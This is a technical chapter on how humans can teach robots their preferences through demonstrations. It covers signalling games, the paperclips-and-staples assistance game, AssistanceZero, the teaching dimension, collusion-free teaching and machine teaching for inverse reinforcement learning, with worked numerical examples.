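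In one experiment, the sender has to cross a 4-by-4 grid from one corner to the opposite corner within eight steps. Most of the 65,536 possible sequences of eight moves never reach that corner. Twenty routes are the shortest possible, and longer routes also earn the full reward if the sender arrives in time. Sokota and colleagues' method conveyed one of 128 messages with little or no loss. When they instead trained a sender by ordinary reinforcement learning and paired it with a receiver that always drew the best possible inference, the receiver identified the message only slightly more than half the time.

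Their method starts from a policy that does the task well while choosing actions as randomly as possible. The sender then chooses among those actions according to the message instead of at random. If going right and going down are equally good first moves, for example, the sender can go right for half of the messages and down for the other half. Averaged over all messages, every action keeps its original probability, so the expected reward stays the same. Sokota and colleagues used this method to send black-and-white images of 22 by 22 pixels through games of Pong without any pixel errors, while the sender played at or near the maximum score.

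Unlike these messages, preferences affect what counts as doing the task well. But when a preference leaves several actions equally good, the demonstrator can use the choice between them to convey information without doing the task any worse. Ben could walk on the left side of the street to show that he likes the park, if he and the robot had agreed on this beforehand. Sokota's sender and receiver likewise both have to know the original policy and the procedure for matching messages to actions.

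### The paperclips-and-staples game

Without a free choice of this kind, teaching costs reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out when the cost is worth paying in their paperclips-and-staples game. A human makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes a much larger batch on its own. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each of them has three options:

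| | Only staples | Some of each | Only paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 staples, worth 2(1 − θ) | 1 of each, worth 1 | 2 paperclips, worth 2θ |
| Robot | 90 staples, worth 90(1 − θ) | 50 of each, worth 50 | 90 paperclips, worth 90θ |

In this game, a human expert demonstrator takes the best option on her own turn and ignores its effect on the robot. She makes two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. Making one of each is best only if θ is exactly 1/2.

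If she makes two staples, the robot believes that θ lies between 0 and 1/2, with a mean of 1/4. It therefore expects 90 staples to be worth 67.5 and a mixed batch to be worth 50, so it makes the staples.

This works badly for a human with θ = 0.49, who barely prefers staples. Her two staples are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn. A robot that expects an expert will then conclude, slightly wrongly, that θ is exactly 1/2 and make the mixed batch, which is the right action and brings the total to 51.

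To find out when she should do this, compare the two totals. Making staples leads to 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ), or 92(1 − θ). Making one of each leads to 1 + 50, or 51. They are equal when

92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

By symmetry, the same comparison for paperclips gives a threshold of θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. The human therefore makes one of each whenever θ is between the two thresholds.

A robot that knows about this policy has no reason to respond differently. After two staples, its mean for θ is now about 0.22, so it still makes 90 staples. After one of each, its mean is 1/2, so it still makes the mixed batch. Neither side can improve the total by changing its policy alone.

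Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this game to prove that expert demonstration is not always the human's best response, even to a robot that expects expert demonstrations and responds to them as well as possible. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give up some immediate reward to demonstrate in ways that help the robot learn quickly.

The payoffs also show how much the human gains by teaching in this game. With an expert demonstrator, the total is 92 times the value of the preferred item, which averages 3/4, so the expected total is 69. With a teaching demonstrator, θ falls outside the two thresholds with probability 82/92, and the total then averages 71.5. It falls between them with probability 10/92, and the total is then 51. The expected total is

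(82/92) × 71.5 + (10/92) × 51 ≈ 69.272.

If the robot knew θ from the start, the human would make two of her favourite item, which together would be worth 1.5 on average. The robot would make the mixed batch only if θ lay between 4/9 and 5/9. Across all values of θ, the robot's output would be worth 67.778 on average, bringing the total to about 69.278.

| What the robot has to go on | Expected total reward |
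|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.5 |
| An expert demonstration | 69 |
| A teaching demonstration | 69.272 |
| The true θ | 69.278 |

Three signals are too few to identify θ. For example, after seeing two staples, the robot can't tell whether θ is 0 or 0.4. But it has only three batches to choose from, and three signals are almost enough to choose the right one. Teaching closes about 98 percent of the gap between an expert demonstration and full knowledge of θ.

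That gap was small to begin with, because ordinary expert behaviour had already raised the total from 51.5 to 69. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the game to prove that a gap can exist, and it does not show how large the gap would be in a real task.

### When teaching is worth its cost

The human in this game teaches only when the improvement in what the robot makes is worth more than what she gives up on her own turn. If θ = 0.445, a robot that knew this value would make the mixed batch, which is worth 0.05 more than 90 staples. To bring that about, the human would have to give up 0.11 on her own turn. She makes two staples instead, as she would if θ = 0, so the robot can't distinguish the two values and makes 90 staples.

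How much the human teaches therefore depends on how much the robot will later make. If it made batches of only 9 or 5 + 5, the lower threshold would satisfy 11(1 − θ) = 6, so she would start teaching at θ ≈ 0.455. If it made ten full batches, she would start at θ ≈ 0.4446, very close to the point where the robot's best choice changes.

Ben can use the same calculation to decide whether to sit in the park. Suppose the usual bakery is about to close for some days, and each morning the robot will have to choose between the park and the bakery across town, a trip worth 3 points. If the robot gives even odds to Anna's preferences and his, he will lose 1 point a day. If he spends one morning in the park beforehand, he loses 6 points, but the robot's estimate of θ rises from 2 to about 3.5, which is enough to change its choice. The morning in the park is worthwhile if the closure will last more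 than six days.

Signalling is often much more wasteful when the two sides want different things. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) surveys the economic theory, which started with models such as Michael Spence's account of education, in which able workers get extra education to distinguish themselves from less able ones. In the standard separating outcome, all workers except those of the lowest ability do worse than they would if employers could see how able they were. They still get the extra education because it brings them a higher wage. A human who shares her reward with the robot has no incentive to signal wastefully, because a signal that loses more reward than it gains would lower her own reward too.

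### Pooling and separating

In this theory, a sender has private information, called its type, and a receiver sees only the sender's signal. In preference teaching, the type is θ and the signal is the demonstration. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Sobel defines a separating equilibrium as one in which different types send different signals, so the receiver can infer the type completely. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal and the receiver learns nothing about the type.

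Many equilibria lie in between. In the paperclips-and-staples game, the values of θ fall into three groups, and the human sends a different signal for each group. A human with θ = 41/92 is indifferent between the signal for the group below her and the signal for the group above. Sobel describes a similar division into groups in a model he developed with Vincent Crawford, where the sender always wants the receiver to go a little further than the receiver would like, for instance by spending more on a public project. This conflict of interest limits how finely the groups can divide the types. The human and the robot have no conflict of interest, but they have only three signals, and sending some of them means giving up reward.

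Common interests don't guarantee successful communication either. Suppose Ben is equally likely to want tea, coffee or cocoa, and can put out a red, white or blue mug to tell the robot which. If each drink has its own mug and the robot knows which is which, he always gets the right drink. But if he always puts out the red mug and the robot makes tea whatever the mug, he gets the right drink only a third of the time, and neither of them can fix this alone. Varying the mug won't help Ben, because the robot will still make tea, and looking at the mug won't help the robot, because it is always red. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Sobel points out that when the choice of signal doesn't itself make either side better or worse off, a game that has any equilibrium also has a babbling one, even if the two sides have identical interests.

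They can also get stuck with a convention that only partly works. Ben might use the red mug for both tea and coffee, and pick white or blue at random for cocoa. If the robot makes tea when it sees the red mug and cocoa otherwise, he gets the right drink two times out of three, and again neither can improve on this by changing only their own behavior.

Babbling, where the sender's actions reveal nothing about the message, is harder to escape when signalling means giving up reward. In an example from Sokota and colleagues, a sender has one of two equally likely messages and chooses among actions worth 4, 3 and 0. Both sides receive a bonus ζ if the receiver guesses the message correctly. If the sender always takes the action worth 4 and the receiver guesses at random, their expected reward is 4 + ζ/2. If the sender takes the action worth 4 for one message and the action worth 3 for the other,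 their expected reward is 3.5 + ζ, which is higher whenever ζ is above 1. With ζ = 10, the expected rewards are 9 and 13.5.

Sokota and colleagues explain how two learning algorithms can nonetheless settle on the worse arrangement. The sender first learns to take the action worth 4 every time. Because the action is always the same, the receiver learns to ignore it, and then the sender would only lose reward by varying it.

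Preference teaching has an advantage here, because the demonstrator's actions usually reveal something about her preferences even before she tries to teach. If the robot in the paperclips-and-staples game ignored the human, she would make whatever she liked best. Her choice would then contain useful information about θ, and the robot would do better by paying attention to it, so complete babbling can't last in this game.

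Bad conventions can last, though. Suppose humans who want staples make two paperclips, humans who want paperclips make two staples, and the robot knows this. The robot can tell the three groups apart as well as before, and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. But the human spends her turn making the item she likes less, unless she makes one of each. The expected total is about 68.28, which is less than they would get with an expert demonstrator who didn't try to teach.

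Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the optimal pair of policies as the best that the human and robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. They acknowledge that programming both sides with an agreed policy is clearly infeasible, but suggest that the solution might help train people to be better teachers. Without coordination, the human and robot may assume different conventions, a problem that a later section discusses.

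### Finding a good way to teach

Even with perfect coordination, a good teaching policy can be hard to compute. For a single step, the policy assigns an action to every possible θ, so with four actions and ten values of θ there are over a million policies to compare.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a single planner can solve the game for both players, using only the information they share. At each step, it picks an action for the robot and a rule giving the human's action for each possible θ. This turns the game into a standard planning problem with a hidden state, consisting of the world state and θ. This is much easier than a general problem in which two players each have private information, but the planner still has to consider every possible rule for the human.

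*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* removes this last difficulty. Because the human knows everything relevant, the planner can fix the robot's response to each action and then compute the human's best action separately for each θ. In a cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the time for an exact solution from about 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds.

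The paper also looks at the teaching that results. In one version of the game, a person and a robot cook together, and the robot doesn't know whether the person wants a sandwich or tomato soup. The sandwich needs meat and two slices of bread, and the soup needs meat, one slice of bread and two tomatoes. If the person doesn't consider the robot when she chooses her first ingredient, she is equally likely to pick any type of ingredient her meal needs. If she picks bread, a robot that first thought the two meals equally likely will think there is a 60 percent chance she wants a sandwich, so it could easily make a mistake.

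In the best joint solution, she always picks tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would be a poor choice if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich because she would have picked tomatoes if she had wanted soup. Across versions of the game with different numbers of recipes, the pair that used the joint solution always made the right dish, while the pair without deliberate teaching failed up to half the time.

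These results come from simulated people who carry out the solution perfectly. The paper also reports a pilot study with 12 participants, most with a technical background, which found some encouraging signs that people teach when they work with a robot. The paper describes the study as very preliminary, and the participants knew which of their two robots was designed on the assumption that they would teach it.

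### Teaching a robot to navigate

Exact solutions are impractical for larger problems, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested an approximate method in 2016. The human moves through a grid for the first half of the time while the robot watches. The robot then starts from a random position and has to collect as much reward as it can in the second half. The reward in each square depends on how close the square is to a few fixed points, called features. θ gives each feature a weight between −1 and 1. The robot knows where the features are but not their weights.

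The robot estimates θ with maximum-entropy IRL, which looks for weights that would lead a noisily optimal person to collect the observed amounts of each feature. To teach this robot, the human chooses the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the total amount of each feature along the path, so the first term is the reward the human collects. φ_θ is the average amount of each feature that the robot would predict for a person with parameter θ. The second term therefore penalises paths that would lead the robot away from the true θ, and η sets the weight the human gives this penalty relative to reward. A robot that allows for noise predicts that someone who likes two places will spend some time in both, so the teaching path visits both.

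The experiment compared this teaching path with an expert demonstration for each of 500 random reward parameters, with either 3 or 10 features. After a teaching path, the robot lost less reward through its mistakes, predicted behaviour closer to what the true reward implied, and inferred weights that gave a more accurate map of rewards. All three differences were highly significant. On the last two measures, teaching had a larger advantage with 3 features than with 10, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take as a sign that fewer features are easier to teach.

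The simulated teacher had a large advantage over most real teachers because it had an exact model of how the robot would interpret its path. The robot's algorithm was designed for ordinary noisy behaviour, not for teaching. Teaching can therefore help even when the learner doesn't account for it, as long as the teacher knows how the learner will interpret its actions.

The teaching rule also explains why the robot lost the least reward when it expected moderately noisy behaviour. A teacher following the rule imitates what the robot expects from somebody with the true θ, which works only if the robot expects different behaviour for different θ. A robot that assumes β = 0 expects Anna and Ben each to be in the park on half of all mornings. At β = 0.2, it expects Ben there on 23 percent of mornings and Anna on 12 percent. At β = 5, it expects practically no visits from either. Matching these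 expectations therefore helps Ben distinguish himself from Anna most near β = 0.2, where the gap is largest, and hardly at all at either extreme.

### Inferring goals from ordinary actions at a larger scale

These games involve a handful of actions and simple rewards. *AssistanceZero* tests a much larger assistance game, in which a person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft and an assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. The world has 1,100 positions, each either empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. θ is the complete plan of the house, so it has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values. Every correct change to a block earns 1 point and every incorrect one loses 1 point.

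The game has slightly more than 20,000 different actions, although most are impossible at any given moment. Under the capacity limit, the builder would need more than 90 actions to single out one of 10⁴⁰⁰ plans, even with a perfect code and every action always available.

The assistant needs far less information than this, partly because most of those plans look nothing like a house. It trains on real house designs and learns, for example, what a roof usually looks like once somebody has started one. It can also help before it knows the whole plan. It only needs the outline to dig out the foundation, while adding the final decorations requires much more specific information.

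To train the assistant, the researchers needed a simulated builder that behaves like a person. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several models of their behaviour. A model that used reinforcement learning to approximate Boltzmann rationality predicted people's actions far worse than models that imitated the recordings. It also built too fast, finishing 79 percent of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25 percent in the same time. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation with planning, which predicted people's actions well and built at about their speed.

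The assistant also needed a different way to learn. Most of its early guesses are wrong and lose points, so an assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm soon learned to build almost nothing. The new version learns to predict the plan and the person's next actions as a separate task, and uses these predictions to decide what to do. With the same simulated builder, it built 27 percent of the house, while the assistant trained with the standard algorithm built at most 7 percent.

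In a later test with the more realistic builder, the assistant built about 26 percent of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that had learned by imitating a human expert built 3 percent. Real participants gave the new assistant an average helpfulness rating of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions to finish the house than when they built alone.

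Ordinary building can therefore reveal enough for an assistant to be useful, even when the assistant could never identify the full plan in advance. However, the participants knew exactly what they were aiming for, because the researchers had told them which house to build. People who design a house as they go would be harder to help.

The results also don't measure the benefit of deliberate teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the human as a player who can change her behaviour to influence what the robot learns. *AssistanceZero* instead keeps the model of the person fixed during training, and the assistant learns the best response to it. The simulated builder never gives up reward to teach.

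Some of the builder's most informative actions required no extra effort. In one case, the assistant had built the walls too high, and the builder broke one of the surplus blocks. This correct change earned a point and also showed the assistant how high the walls should be. The assistant then removed the rest of the surplus blocks.

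## How many examples a teacher needs

One example can be enough, as with the broken block in Minecraft. Computational learning theory studies how few examples a learner needs when the teacher chooses them well. Most of its results concern yes-or-no rules, where each example is a single case with its correct answer.

*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines the standard measure, the teaching dimension. An instance is a possible case, and a concept is a rule that assigns yes or no to every instance. A concept class contains all the rules the learner considers possible, and the target is the true rule. In preference teaching, the instances might be offers, and each θ would correspond to the rule that assigns yes to the offers a person accepts.

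Goldman and Kearns assume only that the learner is consistent, which means that it never settles on a rule that contradicts an example it has seen. If several rules still fit, it may pick any of them. A teaching set is therefore a set of examples that fits the target and no other concept in the class. The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest teaching set for the hardest target:

TD(C) = max over c in C of (size of the smallest teaching set for c).

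A teaching set exists only if each rival concept gives a different answer from the target on at least one available example. This is the information completeness condition, with examples in place of action sequences. When it holds, the teaching dimension is the fewest examples needed to rule out every rival.

### A threshold on 1,000 offers

Suppose a robot is learning how much money would persuade Ben to give up an hour in the park. It considers offers from 1 to 1,000 pence and assumes he either accepts every offer at or above some amount or refuses them all. That makes 1,001 possible concepts.

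If the lowest offer he accepts is 613p, a teacher can show this with two examples, his refusal of 612p and his acceptance of 613p. The refusal rules out the 612 lower thresholds. The acceptance rules out the 387 higher ones and the possibility that he refuses everything. If he accepts 1p or refuses 1,000p, one example is enough. The teaching dimension is therefore 2, and would still be 2 with a million offers.

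A robot that chooses its own questions needs about 10 of them, because each answer can halve the remaining range and a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. If it sees Ben's responses to random offers instead, it has to wait until both 612p and 613p have come up, which takes 1,500 offers on average. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) makes the same comparison for a threshold anywhere between 0 and 1. To locate the threshold within 0.001, a learner needs around 1,000 random examples, about 10 queries of its own or 2 examples from a teacher.

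The teacher needs fewer examples because he already knows where the threshold is. Goldman and Kearns show that, in the worst case, a learner who chooses the questions must ask at least as many as the teaching dimension. Any series of questions that identifies the target is itself a teaching set, so a teacher could have used it.

These counts assume error-free answers. A Boltzmann-rational Ben hardly cares whether he takes an offer near his threshold, so he would accept 612p or 613p about half the time. If β = 1 and a penny is worth 0.1 to him, the robot would need roughly the 2,400 choices calculated earlier to tell whether he is indifferent at 613p or at 614p. Two examples are enough only if Ben reports the answers his rule gives instead of making his usual noisy choices.

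### One harmful food, or none

Now suppose that at most one of 1,000 foods makes Ben ill. The concept class contains 1,000 singletons, each with one harmful food, and the empty set, which means that no food is harmful. If walnuts make him ill, the teacher needs only one example to show it. If nothing makes him ill, the teacher has to show that each of the 1,000 foods is harmless, because each example rules out only one singleton.

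This class has as many concepts and instances as the threshold class, but its teaching dimension is 1,000 instead of 2. No class of 1,001 concepts can have a larger one, since one example is always enough to rule out each rival. The empty set is the only concept in the class that is hard to teach. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever a class has the largest possible teaching dimension for its size, removing one particular concept reduces it to 1.

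A worst case that depends on a single concept still matters if that concept is common. The average lesson would take only about two examples if all 1,001 concepts were equally likely, but about 900 if 90 percent of people could eat everything. Preferences can have the same structure, in which case a robot that must be certain its owner has no unusual dislikes needs the longest lesson with most owners.

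The teacher needs this many examples because the robot has to be certain. A robot that assumed Ben could eat everything would be wrong about at most one food in 1,000. Learning theorists measure how hard it is to learn approximately from random examples with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of instances on which the class contains every combination of answers. This class has a VC dimension of 1, because no concept makes two foods harmful. Whether an approximate answer is good enough depends on how badly Ben would be harmed by eating the one food the robot got wrong.

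### Rules with several conditions

Preferences often combine several requirements. Suppose Anna is looking for a flat, and the robot knows 20 features that each flat may or may not have. She insists on a lift, a balcony and no carpets, and doesn't care about the other 17 features. Goldman and Kearns's construction teaches this rule with five examples. Two are flats she would accept, which both meet her three requirements but differ in every other feature. The robot can tell from these that the other features don't matter. The remaining three are flats she would reject, each the same as the first accepted flat except that it fails a different requirement.

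The number of examples grows with the number of requirements and hardly depends on the number of features. The exception is again a person who says no to everything. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) include this case in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* and find that it requires every possible example, which here means 2²⁰ flats, or more than a million.

Other rules are hard to teach even though they are fairly short. Servedio (2001) proves in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that the teaching dimension grows exponentially for a class of such rules, all of them logical formulas built without negation.

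Finding the smallest teaching set can also be hard. Goldman and Kearns show that it is equivalent to the set cover problem. Each example covers the rivals it rules out, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together cover them all. No known algorithm solves every large case quickly. A teacher can instead keep choosing the example that rules out the most remaining rivals, and the number of examples used will be within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

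### Learners that expect a helpful teacher

A consistent learner does not account for somebody having chosen its examples. But if the robot accounts for Ben trying to teach it, one harmless meal should be enough to suggest that he can eat everything, because he would have told it if walnuts made him ill.

Zilles and colleagues compare several ways to make this reasoning precise. In Balbach's model, the learner considers how many examples it has received. Every singleton can be taught with one example, so a learner that receives a second can conclude that the target is the empty set. In their own subset teaching model, the learner considers which examples a teacher would use for each concept. It can then identify the empty set from a single harmless meal, because no singleton's smallest teaching set contains one.

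Their other model, recursive teaching, sorts the concepts into layers. The teacher and learner first set aside the concepts with the smallest teaching sets in the whole class, then repeat this with the remaining concepts until none are left. A concept's examples only have to distinguish it from the others in its own layer and in later layers. The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples that any concept needs in this model.

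For the foods, the first layer contains all the singletons, which need one example each. That leaves only the empty set, which needs no examples because there are no other sets left to rule out. The recursive teaching dimension is therefore 1. If Ben names no harmful food, the robot concludes that there isn't one.

With the same method, the threshold class also needs only one example per concept. The first layer contains the two extreme cases, accepting everything and refusing everything. Once these are removed, the lowest and highest remaining thresholds each need one example, and so on towards the middle. To teach 613p, Ben only has to refuse 612p. A learner that only ruled out inconsistent concepts would still have 389 to choose from, but this learner also reasons that a Ben with a higher threshold would have refused a higher offer.

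| How the learner gets its examples | Threshold on 1,000 offers | One harmful food in 1,000, or none |
|---|---|---|
| At random, average for the hardest target | 1,500 | about 7,500 |
| From its own questions, worst case | 10 | 1,000 |
| From a teacher, for any consistent learner | 2 | 1,000 |
| From a teacher, in Balbach's model | 2 | 2 |
| From a teacher, with recursive teaching | 1 | 1 |

Teaching about flats also takes fewer examples. Zilles and colleagues show that two examples are enough for any rule of this kind, however many features there are. For Anna, these are the two flats she would accept. They leave a consistent learner with eight possible rules, one for each subset of her three requirements. A learner that expects help infers that any feature she kept the same in both flats matters to her.

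This saving depends on Anna having chosen the flats in order to teach. If she had simply liked two flats that happened to have garages, the robot would wrongly conclude that she insists on a garage.

### Preference-based teaching

*Preference-based Teaching* (2017) describes a more general way for the learner to use such expectations. The teacher and learner share a ranking of the concepts, or possible rules, and the learner always picks the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. "Preference" here means this ranking, not what Ben or Anna wants. The teacher only has to rule out the rivals that the learner doesn't rank below the target. If the ranking places no concept above another, this is ordinary teaching for a consistent learner.

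For a given ranking, let k be the number of examples that the hardest target needs. The preference-based teaching dimension is the smallest k that any ranking without cycles can achieve. The best ranking for the foods puts the empty set first, and the best one for the offers favours thresholds near the middle. Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019) note in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* that preference-based and recursive teaching have the same dimension when the class is finite.

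They can differ for infinite classes, where separating every pair of concepts doesn't guarantee a finite teaching set. *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion* (Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that could describe Ben's afternoons. Suppose he enjoys the park for exactly one hour, from some time x up to but not including x + 1. Any finite set of examples that fits an hour starting at noon also fits one starting slightly earlier. No concept in the class has a finite teaching set, so recursive teaching has no first layer.

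If the learner ranks later starting times higher, one example is enough. Ben shows that he is enjoying the park at noon, which leaves every starting time after 11 and up to 12 possible, and the learner picks 12.

The definition assumes the most helpful ranking, but a real learner may use a different one. If the robot ranks every harmful food above the empty set, teaching it that Ben can eat everything takes 1,000 examples again. Tie-breaking rules in IRL also act as rankings. A learner that favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere needs little evidence to learn that Anna doesn't care about the park, but more to learn that Ben does.

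The ranking may also change during the lesson. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2020) studies learners whose ranking depends on their current guess, so the order of the examples can matter. Suppose the robot always moves to the nearest threshold that fits. If its current guess is 500p, a refusal at 612p moves it to 613p, and an acceptance at 300p moves it to 300p. The teacher can move the robot to any threshold with one example, but has to know its current guess to choose the right example.

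Theorists still don't know how far cooperation can reduce the number of examples in general. Recursive teaching needs an easy concept to start each layer. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (2025) describes the open question of whether every class of VC dimension d contains a concept that a teacher can teach to any consistent learner with a number of examples proportional to d. When d is 1, the class always has a concept that can be taught with one example. *Matching based Parameters* (2026) identifies a recent variant of subset teaching as the first model using unordered sets of examples in which the number needed never exceeds the VC dimension.

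### Rules against collusion

A teacher and learner could reduce the count more easily by agreeing on a code, like the one that used compass directions as digits. Kirkpatrick and colleagues give the standard case, in which the pair number all the instances and concepts and use the i-th instance to teach the i-th concept. One example would then be enough for any class with no more concepts than instances. But that count would show only that the pair had enough signals, not how hard the rules are to tell apart.

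Goldman and Kearns prevent this by requiring the examples to work for every consistent learner. This requirement also excludes a learner that reasons sensibly about its teacher. Goldman and Mathias (1993), in *Teaching a Smarter Learner*, therefore let the teacher choose examples for a particular learner. Under the rule against collusion that became standard after their work, the teacher's examples must be true of the target, and the learner must still identify the target if anyone adds more true examples.

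This excludes a code. Suppose Ben and the robot agree that if he eats food 8 safely, then food 7 makes him ill, if he eats food 21 safely, then food 20 makes him ill, and so on. Ben can't eat food 7, so he eats food 8. Later he happens to eat food 21. Both meals are true examples, but the robot can no longer tell whether the harmful food is 7 or 20. A robot that keeps watching a demonstrator after the lesson will see many examples that he didn't choose for it.

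Recursive teaching passes this test. If Ben has taught a threshold of 613p by refusing 612p, the learner's conclusion doesn't change when it sees him accept 900p. Subset teaching can fail the test, as Zilles and colleagues show for thresholds on three points, such as offers of 1p, 2p and 3p. In their model, a person who accepts 2p or more can teach that threshold by refusing 1p, and a person who accepts only 3p can teach theirs by accepting 3p. A learner that sees both a refusal at 1p and an acceptance at 3p has a complete lesson for each threshold, and both thresholds fit what it has seen.

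Zilles and colleagues think the standard rule may be too strict because it prevents a learner from assuming that the teacher had a reason for every example. That assumption is often sensible when a person is teaching a machine. They propose instead that the method must not depend on how the concepts and instances are numbered or on which answer is called "yes". *Matching based Parameters* notes that recent papers also question whether the standard rule suits every application.

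Fallat and colleagues argue that the rule can also be too weak. Their example has four concepts arranged in a circle, which could be the pairs of consecutive seasons that Ben might like: spring and summer, summer and autumn, autumn and winter, or winter and spring. A consistent learner needs two examples to identify his pair. Under the standard rule one is enough, because Ben can show the first season of his pair and the robot can interpret it that way. But showing the second season would work just as well. If Ben shows spring to mean spring and summer, a robot that expects the second season will conclude that he likes winter and spring, and it will get every other pair wrong too.

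Kirkpatrick and colleagues call this no-clash teaching, because no two concepts fit each other's examples. They prove that no method that obeys the standard rule can use fewer examples in the worst case. Fallat and colleagues' stronger rule also requires that no second teacher could use the same collection of example sets for different concepts. They prove that, for finite classes, preference-based teaching needs the fewest examples of any method that obeys this stronger rule. It needs two examples for the seasons, one more than the ambiguous convention.

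The number of examples therefore depends on what the pair may agree on beforehand. In the case of the seasons, one example is enough if Ben and the robot have already settled which season comes first, but not if they have only just met.

### The machine teaching problem

So far the learner has had to identify a yes-or-no rule exactly. Zhu and colleagues set out a more general problem, called machine teaching, which covers other kinds of learners and allows some error. The teacher chooses a data set D, and a learning algorithm A turns it into an estimate θ̂. One form of the problem is

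minimise Cost(D), subject to Risk(θ̂) ≤ ε and θ̂ = A(D).

The cost may be the number of examples, or it may be higher for examples that are more tiring or difficult. The risk measures how far the result is from what the teacher wants, and ε is the most risk the teacher will tolerate. The teaching dimension is the special case in which the cost is the number of examples, A returns every concept that fits them, and the risk is zero if only the target remains and infinite otherwise.

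The teacher may also have a fixed budget and try to minimise the risk within it. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) uses this version to find good example lessons for people who are learning to teach robots.

To solve either version exactly, the teacher must know the target and the learner's algorithm, including its settings. Zhu and colleagues show this with a learner that fits a straight line through the origin. Suppose the learner has to estimate θ, the value of a morning in the park, and Ben tells it that x mornings are worth y points. Ben's θ is 4, so he could say that one morning is worth 4 points. Ordinary least squares estimates θ as y/x, which correctly gives 4.

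A learner that uses ridge regression pulls its estimate towards zero. With a single example, the estimate is xy/(x² + λ), where λ sets the strength of the pull. If λ = 1, the same example gives an estimate of 2. Ben can correct for this by saying that one morning is worth 8, which brings the estimate to 4. But if λ is really 0, this exaggeration gives an estimate of 8, and if λ is 3, it gives 2.

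Ben could also stay truthful and say that ten mornings are worth 40. The estimate is then 3.96 if λ = 1 and 3.88 if λ = 3. He gets close to 4 without knowing λ, as long as λ isn't too large. If the risk bound allows an error of 0.2, this is the safer lesson.

A teacher can also find out how the learner works before teaching it. In *Know Thy Student*, Wang, Wu and Goodman (2022) gave a simulated teacher five chances to test a ridge regression learner whose λ it didn't know. Its lesson then left the learner with very little error, whereas a teacher that guessed λ at random could leave it with a very large error. When they repeated the experiment with a support vector machine on linearly separable data, all the methods worked within a reasonable number of examples. Knowing the learner therefore matters much more in some problems than in others. These experiments used data without noise.

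Zhu and colleagues point out that a human teacher who can't write down the parameters can still choose representative examples and leave the learner to infer them. But a person demonstrating a preference usually can't choose examples freely, because the environment limits their actions and each demonstration consists of many connected actions. Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021) therefore measure teaching effort in whole demonstrations in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, and *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recasts Zhu's problem as finding the fewest demonstrations that teach a reward.

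## Choosing demonstrations for a learner that infers rewards

A learner that infers rewards can usually learn an optimal policy without seeing the right action in every state. A few well-chosen actions can narrow down the reward enough for the learner to work out the rest by planning. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum, gives a procedure for choosing these actions.

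### When a set of demonstrations is sufficient

The procedure assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal. As derived earlier, each state-action pair she demonstrates confines the weights to several half-spaces, one for each action she passed over. The weights that satisfy all these constraints form a region, which shrinks as she demonstrates more but never becomes smaller than the region for her whole policy. A set of demonstrations is sufficient when the two regions are the same, because showing the rest of the policy would not shrink the region further.

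Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of two rows and three columns. The top middle cell is grey, the other five are white, and the task ends in the top left cell. A white cell gives reward w, a grey cell gives reward g, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the top right cell, the optimal policy goes down and around the grey cell, although the straight route is two moves shorter.

The detour passes through five white cells, counting the first and last, so it is worth w(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴). The straight route is worth w + γg + γ²w. The detour is at least as good when

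g ≤ (1 + γ² + γ³)w = 2.539w.

The policy also implies w ≤ 0, because an agent rewarded for white cells would delay finishing. These two constraints describe every reward for which the policy is optimal.

Suppose a demonstration starts in the bottom right cell. Both routes from there to the top left take three moves, so avoiding the grey cell shows only that grey is no better than white. The constraints are g ≤ w and w ≤ 0, so the two weights could be equal. A demonstration from the top right cell gives both constraints of the whole policy, so it is enough on its own.

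The choice of starting cell affects what the learner does later. If the true weights are −1 for white and −3 for grey, the detour from the top right is worth −4.10 and the straight route −4.51. A learner that has settled on equal weights takes the straight route.

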